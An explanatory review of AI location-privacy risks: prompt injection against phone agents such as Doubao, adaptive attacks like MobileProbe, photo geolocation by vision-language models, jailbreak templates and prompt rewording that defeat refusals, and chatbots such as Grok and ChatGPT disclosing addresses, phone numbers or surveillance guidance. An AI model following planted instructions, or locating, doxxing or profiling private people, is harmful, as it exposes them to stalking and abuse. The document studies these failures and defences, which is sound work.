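Qwen-VL-Max adopted the attacker's goal in 38 of 40 cases, tied for the highest rate, but achieved it in only two, by far the lowest rate. GPT-4o adopted the goal in 33 cases and achieved it in 30. Ding and colleagues attribute gaps like Qwen-VL-Max's to agents that can't locate the right button or use a tool correctly. Such an agent would therefore become more dangerous if its developer improved only its ability to operate a phone.

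Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low completion rate for a better reason, since it adopted the attacker's goal much less often. But it resisted almost only the openly harmful requests. When an instruction looked innocent, as a request to send someone a location does, it adopted the goal in 81.3% of cases and completed the action in 56.3%.

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran each combination of settings only five times, so their rates are averages over very small samples. When they planted the instruction in a calendar entry, Mobile-Use with Qwen 3.6 adopted it in three of five runs and took an unauthorised step in two. It never completed the instruction, so a test that counted only completed actions would have recorded no successful attacks.

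Giving the agent screenshots as well as the accessibility tree had mixed results as a defense against hidden text. With Gemma 4, screenshots reduced completed attacks on MobileRun from 89% to 62% when the agent planned its steps in advance, but completed attacks rose from 85% to 90% when it acted directly.

Ding and colleagues added a warning that only commands from the authorised user count and that any instructions on the screen come from an attacker. When the warning accompanied the user's request, hijacked plans fell from 82.5% to 10.0% and completed actions from 75.0% to 7.5%. When it was part of the agent's own instructions, the rates were 15.0% and 7.5%. However, the warning described the attack precisely, and the researchers don't report revising their planted text to get around it.

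### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Jin and colleagues' study suggests how much such revision can matter. Their system, MobileProbe, first runs an agent on a task without interference and picks the page where planted text is most likely to influence it. It then writes an instruction to suit that page, runs the agent again, and revises the instruction based on what the agent did, for up to 15 rounds.

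Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% and 8.0% of cases against two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while MobileProbe succeeded in 85.1% and 86.3%. GUI-Owl, a small model designed to run on the phone itself, was more vulnerable to the fixed templates, which succeeded in 34.5% of cases, compared with 85.1% for MobileProbe. Without the rounds of rewriting, MobileProbe's success rate against the first Gemini agent fell to 28.5%.

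These figures count both hijacked plans and completed actions. In 39 of the 83 test cases, the attack was a fake dialog box, and it counted as a success if the agent tapped "Accept", whether or not anything followed. In the other 44, a program checked the result, for example by looking for a message the agent had sent, but a model acting as judge could also count a run in which the agent followed the attacker's instruction but wasn't capable enough to finish. For those 44 cases alone, MobileProbe's success rates were between 78.0% and 81.8%.

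The rates also assume that an attacker can test texts beforehand. They measure how often MobileProbe found a text that worked within its budget, so a single untested message would succeed less often. The assumption is realistic for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy the same phone and test texts on it.

### What location permissions can prevent

An Android app needs the user's permission to read the phone's location, and the user can limit that permission to an approximate position or to times when the app is open. But an app with permission can read the location regardless of who is giving it instructions. In the Doubao attack, Baidu Maps supplied the position, and it presumably had permission because navigation requires it. Doubao only had to operate Baidu Maps, so denying Doubao access to the location would probably not have stopped the attack.

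According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, the Nubia M153 gave Doubao a much broader permission, normally reserved for the manufacturer's own system components, that lets it operate other apps by reading the screen and simulating touches. One expert told Yicai Global that the phone treated Doubao as part of the operating system. An agent with that much control might be able to tap "Allow" when another app requests the user's location, unless the system accepts only a person's touch.

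ByteDance responded to such concerns by saying that Doubao acts only on explicit commands from the user (Caixin Global, 2025). The audio attack undermines that assurance, because Doubao mistook someone else's command for the user's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of language-model agents, which developers generally don't train to question whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it.

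Permissions still limit some attacks. If the user gives Baidu Maps only an approximate position, a live link should reveal only that, though navigation will work less well. Android also requires a special permission before one app can draw over another, so Jin and colleagues excluded that method from their tests. But an attacker needs no permission to send the user an email with instructions, or to show a fake dialog box inside the attacker's own app.

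Blocking agents from an app may protect users better than the location permission does. *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (Singapore Polytechnic, 2025) reports that WeChat and several banking apps blocked Doubao soon after its release, and that ByteDance then restricted what it could do in finance, rewards and gaming. Those restrictions would not obviously cover maps or text messages. *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the second Doubao phone had replaced forced automation with permission, but apps were still blocking it.

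The consumer version can also reach more location data. It can search photos, messages and notes stored on the phone, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Ma writes that a user can ask for a car to the office and the assistant can fill in a saved address. Control of other apps is still a beta feature.

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) presents AgentSentry, which limits an agent's permissions to what the user's current request requires. For a question about the weather and a route, such a system could let the agent open the map but not send a text message, which would have blocked the Doubao attack. It would help less if the user had asked to share their location with a friend, because the agent would then need both permissions and the system would also have to check the recipient.

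*AOHP* (2026) describes a modified version of Android that can hide sensitive data from an agent, track that data and control where it goes. Its developers have tested the security features only in a case study, and they acknowledge that the design depends on approval requests that are clear and not too frequent. Live location sharing would be a demanding test because the text message contains only a link, and the system would have to detect that sending it reveals the phone's position.

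## Photographs: getting a model to say where a picture was taken

A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can often estimate where an ordinary photograph was taken, even if the file contains no coordinates. The person asking needs only a picture that someone has posted, not access to the victim's phone or accounts.

People could work out where a photograph was taken before chatbots existed. In a case reported in 2019, a man in Japan found where a pop singer lived from a reflection in her eyes in her selfies, and assaulted her. That took patience and some skill, but models have since made it cheap for anyone to try. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini-3-Flash locate 525 photographs for $95.38, or about 18 cents each.

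### How a model places a photograph

The software converts the picture into numbers, which enter the model's context along with the question. The model then combines what it recognises in the image with what it learned about places during training. Plants and terrain may suggest a region, road markings or the language on a sign may suggest a country, and a shop name may identify the street.

Shi and colleagues examined the reasoning Gemini-3-Flash gave for photographs it had placed correctly. When it came within 1 km, it cited signs in 69.2% of cases, small pieces of infrastructure in 65.7% and architecture in 55.9%. For rougher placements, within 200 km, it mostly cited the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%). These shares are only a guide, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer.

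Models can also combine clues. One test image showed a shopping street with the names of three chains. None of the names alone identified a city, but the model found a development in Texas where all three had branches.

Web search helps most with the last step, pinpointing the location within a known area. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6% of the photographs within 1 km. With web search it placed 11.1%, although the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. Their method, GeoTrace, makes the model list the visible clues before it considers any location, then narrow the area in stages using web search. With GeoTrace, the model placed 17.0% of the photographs within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km.

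Seeing more views of the same place also helps a model locate it. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, let models turn the camera in Google Street View and guess again. By the fifth guess, the mean error had fallen by 28.1% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone with a single photograph can't turn the camera, but people often post several pictures from one place.

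Reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online, made GPT-4o less accurate. When the model was given ten results from Google Lens, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km. Jay and colleagues suspect that irrelevant matches misled it. They also report that the share of guesses in the correct country fell from 80% to 4%, which is hard to believe because half of the guesses were still within 368 km. A scoring fault may explain part of that drop.

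### An agent that chooses its own tools

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that uses reverse image search more selectively. The agent first scores how hard the photograph looks to locate, then chooses its tools, combines the evidence and checks its answer. If the answer is incomplete, it tries another tool. It can crop the picture to its informative parts, and it discards search results that don't closely resemble the original.

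The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, sorted into five levels of difficulty. A second model judged whether the named country, region and city were right, so the study doesn't report how far off the guesses were. On the 349 "difficult" photographs, OpenAI's o3 named the right country 35.5% of the time by itself and 40.1% as part of the agent. It named the right city 9.7% of the time by itself and 11.7% as part of the agent. On "moderate" photographs, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone.

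The share of "unknown" answers changed more, falling from 45.8% to 22.6% on difficult photographs. The share of correct countries rose by only 4.6 percentage points, so the agent added about four wrong answers for every right one.

### Measured accuracy, 2025 to 2026

Most other studies measure the distance over the Earth's surface between the model's guess and the true position. For latitudes $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, with differences $\Delta\phi$ in latitude and $\Delta\lambda$ in longitude, the haversine formula gives

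$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2} + \cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}},$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius.

In early 2025, Jay and colleagues used this measure on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. They write in their abstract that "many" models had median errors under 300 km, but in the full results only four of sixteen did. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest median error, at 183 km. Eight volunteers with little or no practice had a median error of 3,737 km.

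In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a median error of 9.2 km for Gemini-3-Flash. Their 525 photographs came from six world regions and excluded famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. The error was about a twentieth of that in the earlier study, but the two studies used different kinds of photographs and different prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to better models alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tested newer models on about 100 images from the Street View collection.

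| Study | Photographs | Distance measure | Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay and colleagues, early 2025 | 1,602 Street View images | Haversine | o1 | 183 km | not reported |
| | | | GPT-4o | 216 km | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | About 100 Street View images | Geodesic, which allows for the Earth's flattened shape | GPT-5 | 178 km | 5.1% |
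| | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 107 km | 11.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, October 2026 | 525 ordinary photographs | Great-circle | GPT-5-mini | 28.9 km | 17.0% |
| | | | Gemini-3-Flash | 9.2 km | 25.7% |

GPT-5 was barely better than o1 on Street View images. These come from random points near a city and may show little except a road, while people tend to photograph things worth looking at. Much of the apparent progress therefore probably comes from the choice of photographs and GeoTrace. The models may also have seen some of Shi and colleagues' photographs in training, since most came from public datasets.

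(The haversine formula in Jay and colleagues' paper lacks the factor of 2. This is probably a misprint, because the later test gave similar distances with standard software.)

Some errors were also far larger than the medians. Gemini-3-Flash had a mean error of 521 km, and about 5% of its guesses were more than 2,500 km off.

### Homes and people in the picture

Street scenes are a poor guide to the photographs that put people at risk, so Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures of their own for *Doxing via the Lens*, staging selfies and other everyday scenes in six areas of California. They call the collection DoxBench and sort its sensitive photographs into three levels. Level 1 shows an identifiable person in a public place. Level 2 shows a home or its immediate surroundings, such as a porch or fenced garden, with no identifiable person. Level 3 shows an identifiable person in one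 of these private settings. A separate group, prompted by the case in Japan, tests whether models can use reflections to work out a location.

The main threshold was 564 metres, the radius within which California's privacy law treats a location as "precise". Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7% of the photographs within that distance and GPT-5 located 17.4%, or 22.0% when it could offer three addresses. A group of 268 non-experts, who could search the internet, did so for 6.0%. The reasoning models' average accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points at level 3, which had the most sensitive photographs.

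These results probably flatter the models a little. The required answer format included a US state and ZIP code, which told them the country.

Since models sometimes declined to answer, the researchers also defined a verifiable response rate. For a model $M$ and its responses $R$ to a set of photographs $D$,

$$\text{VRR}_M(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{R \in D} \text{isVerifiable}_M(R),$$

where isVerifiable is 1 if the response gives an address in the required format and 0 otherwise. The address doesn't have to be right, so an invented one also counts.

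Error distances cover only the photographs a model answered. GPT-4o's median error of 0.4 km looks spectacular, but it gave an address for only 13% of the pictures, presumably the easy ones. To put answering and accuracy on one scale, Luo and colleagues use a score called GLARE:

$$\text{GLARE} = 100\left[H(R) + \text{VRR}\cdot\log_2\frac{A_0}{\pi\, d_{50}\,\bar d}\right].$$

Here $A_0$ is the Earth's land area, $d_{50}$ and $\bar d$ are the median and mean errors, and $H(R)$ is a small term for the uncertainty about whether the model will answer. Without the factor of 100, which only makes the numbers larger, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.0 bits and the non-experts 13.1. Each additional bit halves the area left to search, so the model left roughly one-fifteenth of the area that the non-experts did.

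### Refusals and how they failed

Some models refused many of these requests in 2025, but the refusals depended on the wording. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered. Their prompt changed the order of the task and used no false story or claimed authority.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested refusals more directly on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked for coordinates, a full address, or a full address after a list of clues. Claude answered only 29.0% of the requests for coordinates. It answered indirect requests more often, but still refused a fair number.

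More than 94% of the refusals included a detailed description of the location clues and left out only the final answer. A user could give that description to another model, which would then not have to find the clues itself.

The researchers then wrote three jailbreak templates, each giving the model a role and a task that made locating the picture seem appropriate. Placing such templates before the third kind of request raised the verifiable response rate to 100% on both models.

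That figure needs some care. It means that the models always gave an address, and the average address was about 20 km from the true place. The rate was also lower in the study's larger experiments on DoxBench, which used one of the same templates. On level 3 photographs, GPT-5 answered 91.1% and Claude 83.2%, and each placed about 19% within 1 km. On level 2 both answered at least 99%. (Wang and colleagues left out level 1 because they say models can hardly locate those photographs, although Luo and colleagues found them the easiest.)

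Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every level 3 request without a jailbreak and placed 18.2% of the photographs within 1 km, nearly as many as the two jailbroken models. As long as one capable model answers freely, a refusal by another mostly just delays an attacker until they switch models, though it may still stop someone who asks on impulse.

### Answering only as precisely as the photograph warrants

Refusing all questions about where a picture was taken would block a lot of useful work. Journalists check whether a news photograph shows the place in its caption, and rescuers may need to know where a picture of a flood comes from. Travellers want to identify a building in an old holiday photo. A model's guess can be far off, so it is only a starting point for verification, but it can help a journalist choose which streets to compare on a map.

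A model could instead vary the precision of its answer, naming a famous bridge exactly but giving only the country, or nothing, for a picture of somebody's back garden. This follows the theory of contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is appropriate if it suits its setting. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into four small open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect and change.

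One study used 1,198 photographs that people labelled with how much a model should reveal about the location: nothing, the country or city, or the precise place. The models' answers often didn't match these labels, but their internal activations partly reflected them. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a simple classifier using the activations chose the right level for 58.8% of test photographs, while the model's answers did so for 39.9%.

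The method has two steps. First it computes a score from the model's internal state $\mathbf h$ after it has read the photograph and question:

$$u = (\mathbf h - \bar{\mathbf h})^{\top}\mathbf a,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf h}$ is the average state over the example photographs and $\mathbf a$ is the direction along which the examples run from "precise" to "withhold". Two cut-off points divide the scores into the three levels. As the model writes its answer, the software then adjusts its state $\mathbf h_t$ at each step:

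$$\tilde{\mathbf h}_t = \mathbf h_t + \begin{cases}\alpha_A \mathbf v_A & \text{for "withhold"}\\ \mathbf 0 & \text{for "country or city"}\\ \alpha_C \mathbf v_C & \text{for "precise".}\end{cases}$$

The vector $\mathbf v_A$ pushes the answer towards less detail and $\mathbf v_C$ towards more, with strengths $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_C$.

The researchers tested the method with ordinary questions, with up to four repeated requests for more detail, and with malicious prompts that combined hostile instructions in the system prompt, the question and an extra image. The table shows the share of answers that were too precise or too vague, before and after steering.

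| Model | Ordinary: too vague | Ordinary: too precise | Repeated: too precise | Malicious: too precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.0% → 28.9% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 30.9% → 56.4% | 47.3% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% → 10.8% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 53.5% → 39.9% | 59.3% → 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 20.6% → 17.7% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 36.6% → 32.6% | 37.7% → 53.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 40.8% → 27.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 16.2% → 14.2% | 9.4% → 4.2% |

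With ordinary questions, steering reduced excessive detail in all four models, and three of them also gave fewer uselessly vague answers. A written privacy instruction had a worse tradeoff. In Llama, it reduced the share of overly precise answers to 23.9% but raised the share of overly vague ones to 40.7%. Steering lowered scores on general tests of visual question answering by less than three points in eleven of twelve cases.

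Under malicious prompts, steering made three of the four models disclose more than they did without it, probably because the score depends on the whole prompt, including the attacker's text. If that text moves the score to "precise", the software pushes the model to add detail. InstructBLIP was the exception, but its answers became too vague in 66.7% of cases.

Chen and colleagues then recalculated the scoring step using examples of the same attacks. The rate of excessive detail under malicious prompts fell to 44.9% in Qwen3.5-4B but stayed at 53.0% in Llama. InstructBLIP now gave too much detail in answer to ordinary questions 41.4% of the time, more than it did without steering. Attacks worded differently from the examples might succeed more often.

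Even with ordinary questions, the steered models chose the right level only 54% to 59% of the time. Always withholding the location would have scored 40% on the same photographs. On DoxBench, where most pictures show homes, always withholding would have scored about 64%, while the best steered model scored 44%. The idea seems sound, but this version is too weak to protect anyone at risk. What it withholds also depends only on the picture, so it would withhold the same details from a stalker and from the person who lives there.

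### Changing the photograph before posting it

The person who posts a picture can't control which model a stranger will use on it, so several groups have tried to protect the picture itself. Removing the embedded coordinates is sensible but doesn't remove the visible clues. Luo and colleagues found that blurring some of those clues leaves others.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a visible notice in the image stating that geolocation is prohibited raised the share of "unknown" answers from 33% to 94% for o3 and from 21% to 84% for the agent. The notice is in effect an indirect prompt injection on the owner's behalf. Developers are training models to ignore such injections, so the notice will become less effective as that training improves. An attacker can also crop it out.

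#### Changes meant to be invisible

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes that misleads a model but that people should barely notice. Software can't calculate the pattern directly on a commercial model whose internals are secret, so it uses an open model and relies on the same changes misleading the commercial one. Wang and colleagues tested three such methods on level 3 photographs. The share that GPT-5 located to within 1 km fell from 19.1% to between 8.3% and 10.0%, depending on the method.

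Their own method uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each of the later steps, the method adjusts the image so that GeoCLIP, an open model that matches pictures to coordinates, associates it with a false location. The changes affect features of the scene broader than single pixels. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then placed only 2.3% of the pictures within 1 km of their true location, and three evaluators rated the pictures as almost unchanged.

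The protection is much weaker at city level. GPT-5 still placed 33.2% of the protected photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, down from 59.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 46.4%. An optional version also repaints houses, trees and plants to hide the country, but GPT-5 still named the right country for 80% of those pictures.

Social networks usually resize and recompress uploads, which could destroy such delicate changes. Wang and colleagues report that their protection survives this, citing an increase in the average error. However, the share of photographs placed within 1 km of their true location rose from 0% to 3.3% for GPT-5 and from 0% to 10% for Claude. The paper describes a test set of 150 images, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/30, so the 10% may represent only three photographs.

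Software designed to remove adversarial changes from the pictures weakened the protection more, cutting GPT-5's average error from 194 km to 50 km.

#### False clues

Shi and colleagues' GeoShift makes changes that a person could see but might not notice. It picks a false location with a similar climate and landscape, then changes about three clues per picture to match. In one example, it made a ship in California look as if it were in Sydney by changing the lettering and the flag.

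GeoShift protected photographs better than removing the clues did. GPT-5-mini placed 48.4% of the original photographs within 25 km of their true location, compared with 44.0% after the clues were removed and 9.1% after GeoShift. Within 1 km, GeoShift reduced GPT-5-mini's success rate from 17.0% to 2.5% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 25.7% to 3.8%. Recompression had little effect, because a rewritten sign is still legible in a compressed picture.

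The researchers also tried attacks that took the defence into account. The most successful asked for three candidate locations. With GPT-5-mini, at least one of the three was within 25 km of where the picture was taken for 27.1% of the pictures. This is a looser test than a single guess, although a stalker can check all three locations.

In 35% of the cases where GeoShift failed to stop a precise placement, the picture had a distinctive feature that worked like a landmark and that small edits couldn't hide. In the other 65%, the attacking model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. The researchers had excluded famous landmarks from the start, so GeoShift would presumably do worse on a picture that shows one.

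Newer models are a problem for every method of this kind. A photograph's owner can't strengthen the protection on copies that other people have saved, so it has to work against models that don't exist yet. Newer releases have already replaced the models used in the tests. False clues may stay effective longer than pixel patterns because they don't depend on the quirks of one model, but a better model may be better at spotting contradictions.

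False clues that owners add to protect their pictures can also mislead people with good reasons to ask where a picture was taken. A journalist checking a picture of a protest, for example, could place it in the wrong country. Shi and colleagues mention a simpler option, software that warns users when a picture is easy to locate and lets them decide whether to share it.

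## Named people: home addresses and surveillance requests

With a person's name, a model can look up an address instead of inferring a location from clues in a photograph. In the United States, searching the web for a private person's name often turns up a home address. In December 2025, reporters at the technology site Futurism found that xAI's Grok would look up such addresses for anyone who asked. They didn't need a jailbreak, so it is unclear how much jailbreaks matter for this kind of data.

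### Grok and 33 private individuals

*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Dupré, describes a test of the free web version of Grok. Reporters gave it the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with a minimal request and no reason for asking. Ten replies contained the person's correct, current home address. Seven gave a previous home address, and four gave a correct work address. In a dozen cases Grok returned somebody else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright only once.

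These counts add up to 34, so at least one reply belongs to two groups. For example, one list of similar names also included the right person's current address. Grok often also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives, although the reporters had asked only for an address. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests and cited privacy.

Ten out of 33 is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 47%. That interval assumes the names were a random sample, but the article doesn't explain how the reporters chose them. Someone with a rare name is presumably easier to find than someone with a common one. Wrong answers could also send a stalker to an unrelated person's home.

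xAI's terms of service prohibited using Grok to violate a person's privacy. Its model card, a document describing the model and its safeguards, mentioned filters that reject certain classes of harmful request, but requests for personal information were not among the classes it listed. A jailbreak has to get past a safeguard, and these requests hardly ever met one. xAI did not respond to Futurism.

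Later that week, Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok also answered plain requests for help with stalking, which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted. One reply included movement data on a touring pop star. It used fans' recent posts to name hotels where she was supposedly staying, though the article doesn't establish whether she was there. Grok declined to help the reporters meet a professional athlete at his home, but the same reply gave information about where he lived and places he often went. xAI did not immediately reply to questions about these results either.

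### Refusals that point somewhere else

Futurism's screenshots show that at least some of the addresses came from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. Sherman (2026) describes the danger of these companies in *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. Some brokers copy public records, link them to named individuals and sell the result online, often for a few dollars or less and rarely with any serious check on the buyer. Abusers have used these services for decades to find their victims.

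Sherman argues that AI companies can make this problem worse if their chatbots supply an address or tell the user where else to look, or if the companies lobby to keep the mass copying of public records legal. He doesn't expect the lobbying to change much, because AI companies themselves depend on scraping the web.

In January 2026 he asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home address, and all four refused. This was an easy test, since his question named nobody and the models had no address to give. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find an address, and both suggested sources, with warnings about harassment. Gemini named several brokers in that answer, while ChatGPT named some only after one more question.

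Sherman used no false story or special wording, so this wasn't a jailbreak either. The result resembles the refusals on photographs, in which models described all the clues but left out the final answer. He acknowledges that a search engine would also have led him to the brokers, and he blames the brokers first. He leaves open whether a jailbreak would make these chatbots give a real person's address.

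### Plain requests and jailbreaks in ChatGPT

Hussain's study of ChatGPT examined guidance on surveillance and did not try to obtain a real person's address. It used 110 prompts in seven categories, including planning camera networks, writing surveillance code and targeting individuals. Half were direct requests in plain language, and half were jailbreaks, most of which gave the request a fictional, professional or institutional setting. Hussain ran each prompt in a new session without logging in, as a first-time user would, and one person judged every response.

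ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 40 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (72.7%) and 33 of the 55 direct ones (60.0%). Seventeen of the prompts, nine direct and eight jailbreak, were about targeting individuals. Their tasks included building a profile of a named person, identifying the owner of an anonymous account and inferring someone's home from the location tags on their posts. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 12 of the 17 (70.6%), and only five of the 17 responses mentioned law, policy or ethics.

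The paper doesn't split the 12 between direct and jailbreak prompts, but it does split the results from HarmBench, an automatic classifier with a stricter standard. HarmBench classified four of the nine direct responses and six of the eight jailbreak responses as harmful. There are too few prompts to show much about how jailbreaks affect targeting requests.

#### Why subtracting the two rates does not work

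The overall rate was 12.7 percentage points higher for jailbreaks than for direct prompts, but some of that difference may come from the tasks, because every prompt described a different one. It would be reasonable to attribute the whole difference to jailbreaking if each jailbreak had been a reworded direct prompt. Hussain used different tasks to cover more situations and did not intend to measure how well jailbreaks work.

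The two sets also had different mixes of categories. ChatGPT was most compliant with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (91.7%) and least compliant with disinformation requests (44.4%). The jailbreak set had eight combined requests and seven on disinformation, while the direct set had four and eleven. To see how much this matters, suppose that wording had no effect and ChatGPT answered each category at its overall rate. The expected rate for a set would then be

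$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{55}\, r_c,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of the set's prompts in category $c$ and $r_c$ is the share of all prompts in that category that ChatGPT answered. This gives 68.1% for the jailbreak set and 64.7% for the direct set. The mix of categories alone could therefore account for 3.4 of the 12.7 points.

Another problem is that Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT itself. In the pilot, ChatGPT often refused well-known jailbreak phrases, and the final set drew on the strategies that had worked. The 72.7% figure therefore applies to jailbreaks already adapted to ChatGPT, and a phrase copied from a forum would probably do worse. Even without these problems, a difference of 12.7 points between two sets of 55 could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +30 points.

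One part of the study holds the task constant. When a direct prompt failed, Hussain ran it again with a fixed jailbreak prefix, and eight of the 22 failed prompts then succeeded. But ChatGPT's answers vary between runs, so some of the eight might have succeeded on a second attempt without the prefix. A fair test would have repeated the failed prompts both with and without the prefix.

In the study, ChatGPT answered most of the direct requests. A few responses began with a refusal but then supplied what the user wanted. In one, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would combine camera footage, phone records and location data to identify protest organisers. A test that counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" would wrongly record this response as safe.

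### An old address and other people's phone numbers

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. In one case, a software developer in Israel received customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. The article also covered research by Yael Eiger and colleagues into how chatbots can help people find personal information. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), that research was still in progress.

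Guo's article prompted the journalist Matt Novak to ask five chatbots for his own phone number. Novak (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that ChatGPT gave him his former address and a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his number, but ChatGPT gave it in response to a plain request. Novak also tried simple versions of the persuasion used in jailbreaks. He told Grok that it was a matter of life and death, and told Claude that he had once had the number and forgotten it, but both still refused.

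Five months earlier, Futurism had found the opposite, with Grok supplying addresses and ChatGPT declining. The companies may have changed their products between the tests. The requests also differed, since Novak is a journalist with a public profile and Futurism asked about private people. A single test is a poor basis for ranking chatbots by how well they protect addresses.

#### Recall, retrieval and invention

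A chatbot can produce someone's contact details by recalling its training data or by finding them on the web. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the risk from memory "endogenous" and the risk from outside sources "exogenous". According to Novak, the concern over phone numbers rested on the assumption that they came from training data, but his own case looks more like retrieval. His old number and address both appeared in an obscure PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, and ChatGPT seemed to search readily. A model is also less likely to memorise a document that appears only once or twice in its training data.

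The calls to the Israeli developer are harder to explain. Gemini might have reproduced his number from its training data, misread a web page, or generated a plausible number that happened to be his. ChatGPT could hardly have given Willison the correct IP address by chance, but a wrong customer-service number is much weaker evidence that a model had access to real data, because many invented numbers will belong to somebody.

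The problem continued for the rest of the year. In November, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who had been contacted by mistake at least eight times in three months because Gemini and ChatGPT had given his personal number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses.

A person's options for getting an exposed address removed depend on where the model got it. If a chatbot found the address on a web page, removing the page should eventually stop the chatbot from revealing it, provided no copies remain. If the model memorised the address, removing the page has no effect on that model. Models trained on people's journeys raise the same problem with movement data. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools continued to show profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.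 Memorisation could explain these cases, but so could stored copies of the pages.

### Agents that withhold a name they have found

Researchers can separate recall from retrieval by running the same model with and without web search. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) did this in October 2026, testing whether models can identify the speaker in an anonymous interview. A model succeeds if it gives the right name, and the test does not measure whether it can find the person's location.

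Guesses about who is speaking in a real anonymous interview can't be checked against a known answer, so Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work. They based each on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity, and removed direct identifiers such as names. They told each model to identify the speaker, and models with web search could run up to ten searches. The software removed search results from the Reddit forum itself.

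The five best of the 15 model configurations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers. People who introduce themselves to strangers on Reddit and link to their own websites are easier to find than most, so these rates don't apply to the general public. The models were also quite good at judging when they were right. For six of the configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names marked as high-confidence.

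Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without any search. To see what search added, Wen and Li checked whether a model had searched for the correct name before that name appeared in any results. In 22.4% of the interviews, Kimi K3 did this and then answered correctly. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, it still identified 81% of the speakers. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after seeing it in the results, and without search it identified 25% of those speakers. Whether the model searched for the name before or after seeing it was therefore a good guide to whether it already knew the answer.

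#### What the privacy instruction changed

Wen and Li then added a system prompt telling the models not to identify anyone, while the user still asked for a name. They tested it on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker, so the starting accuracy was much higher than in the full set. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect varied greatly.

| Model configuration | Correct names without the instruction | Correct names with the instruction |
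|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with search | 42.0% | 38.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, without search | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% |
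| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0.0% |
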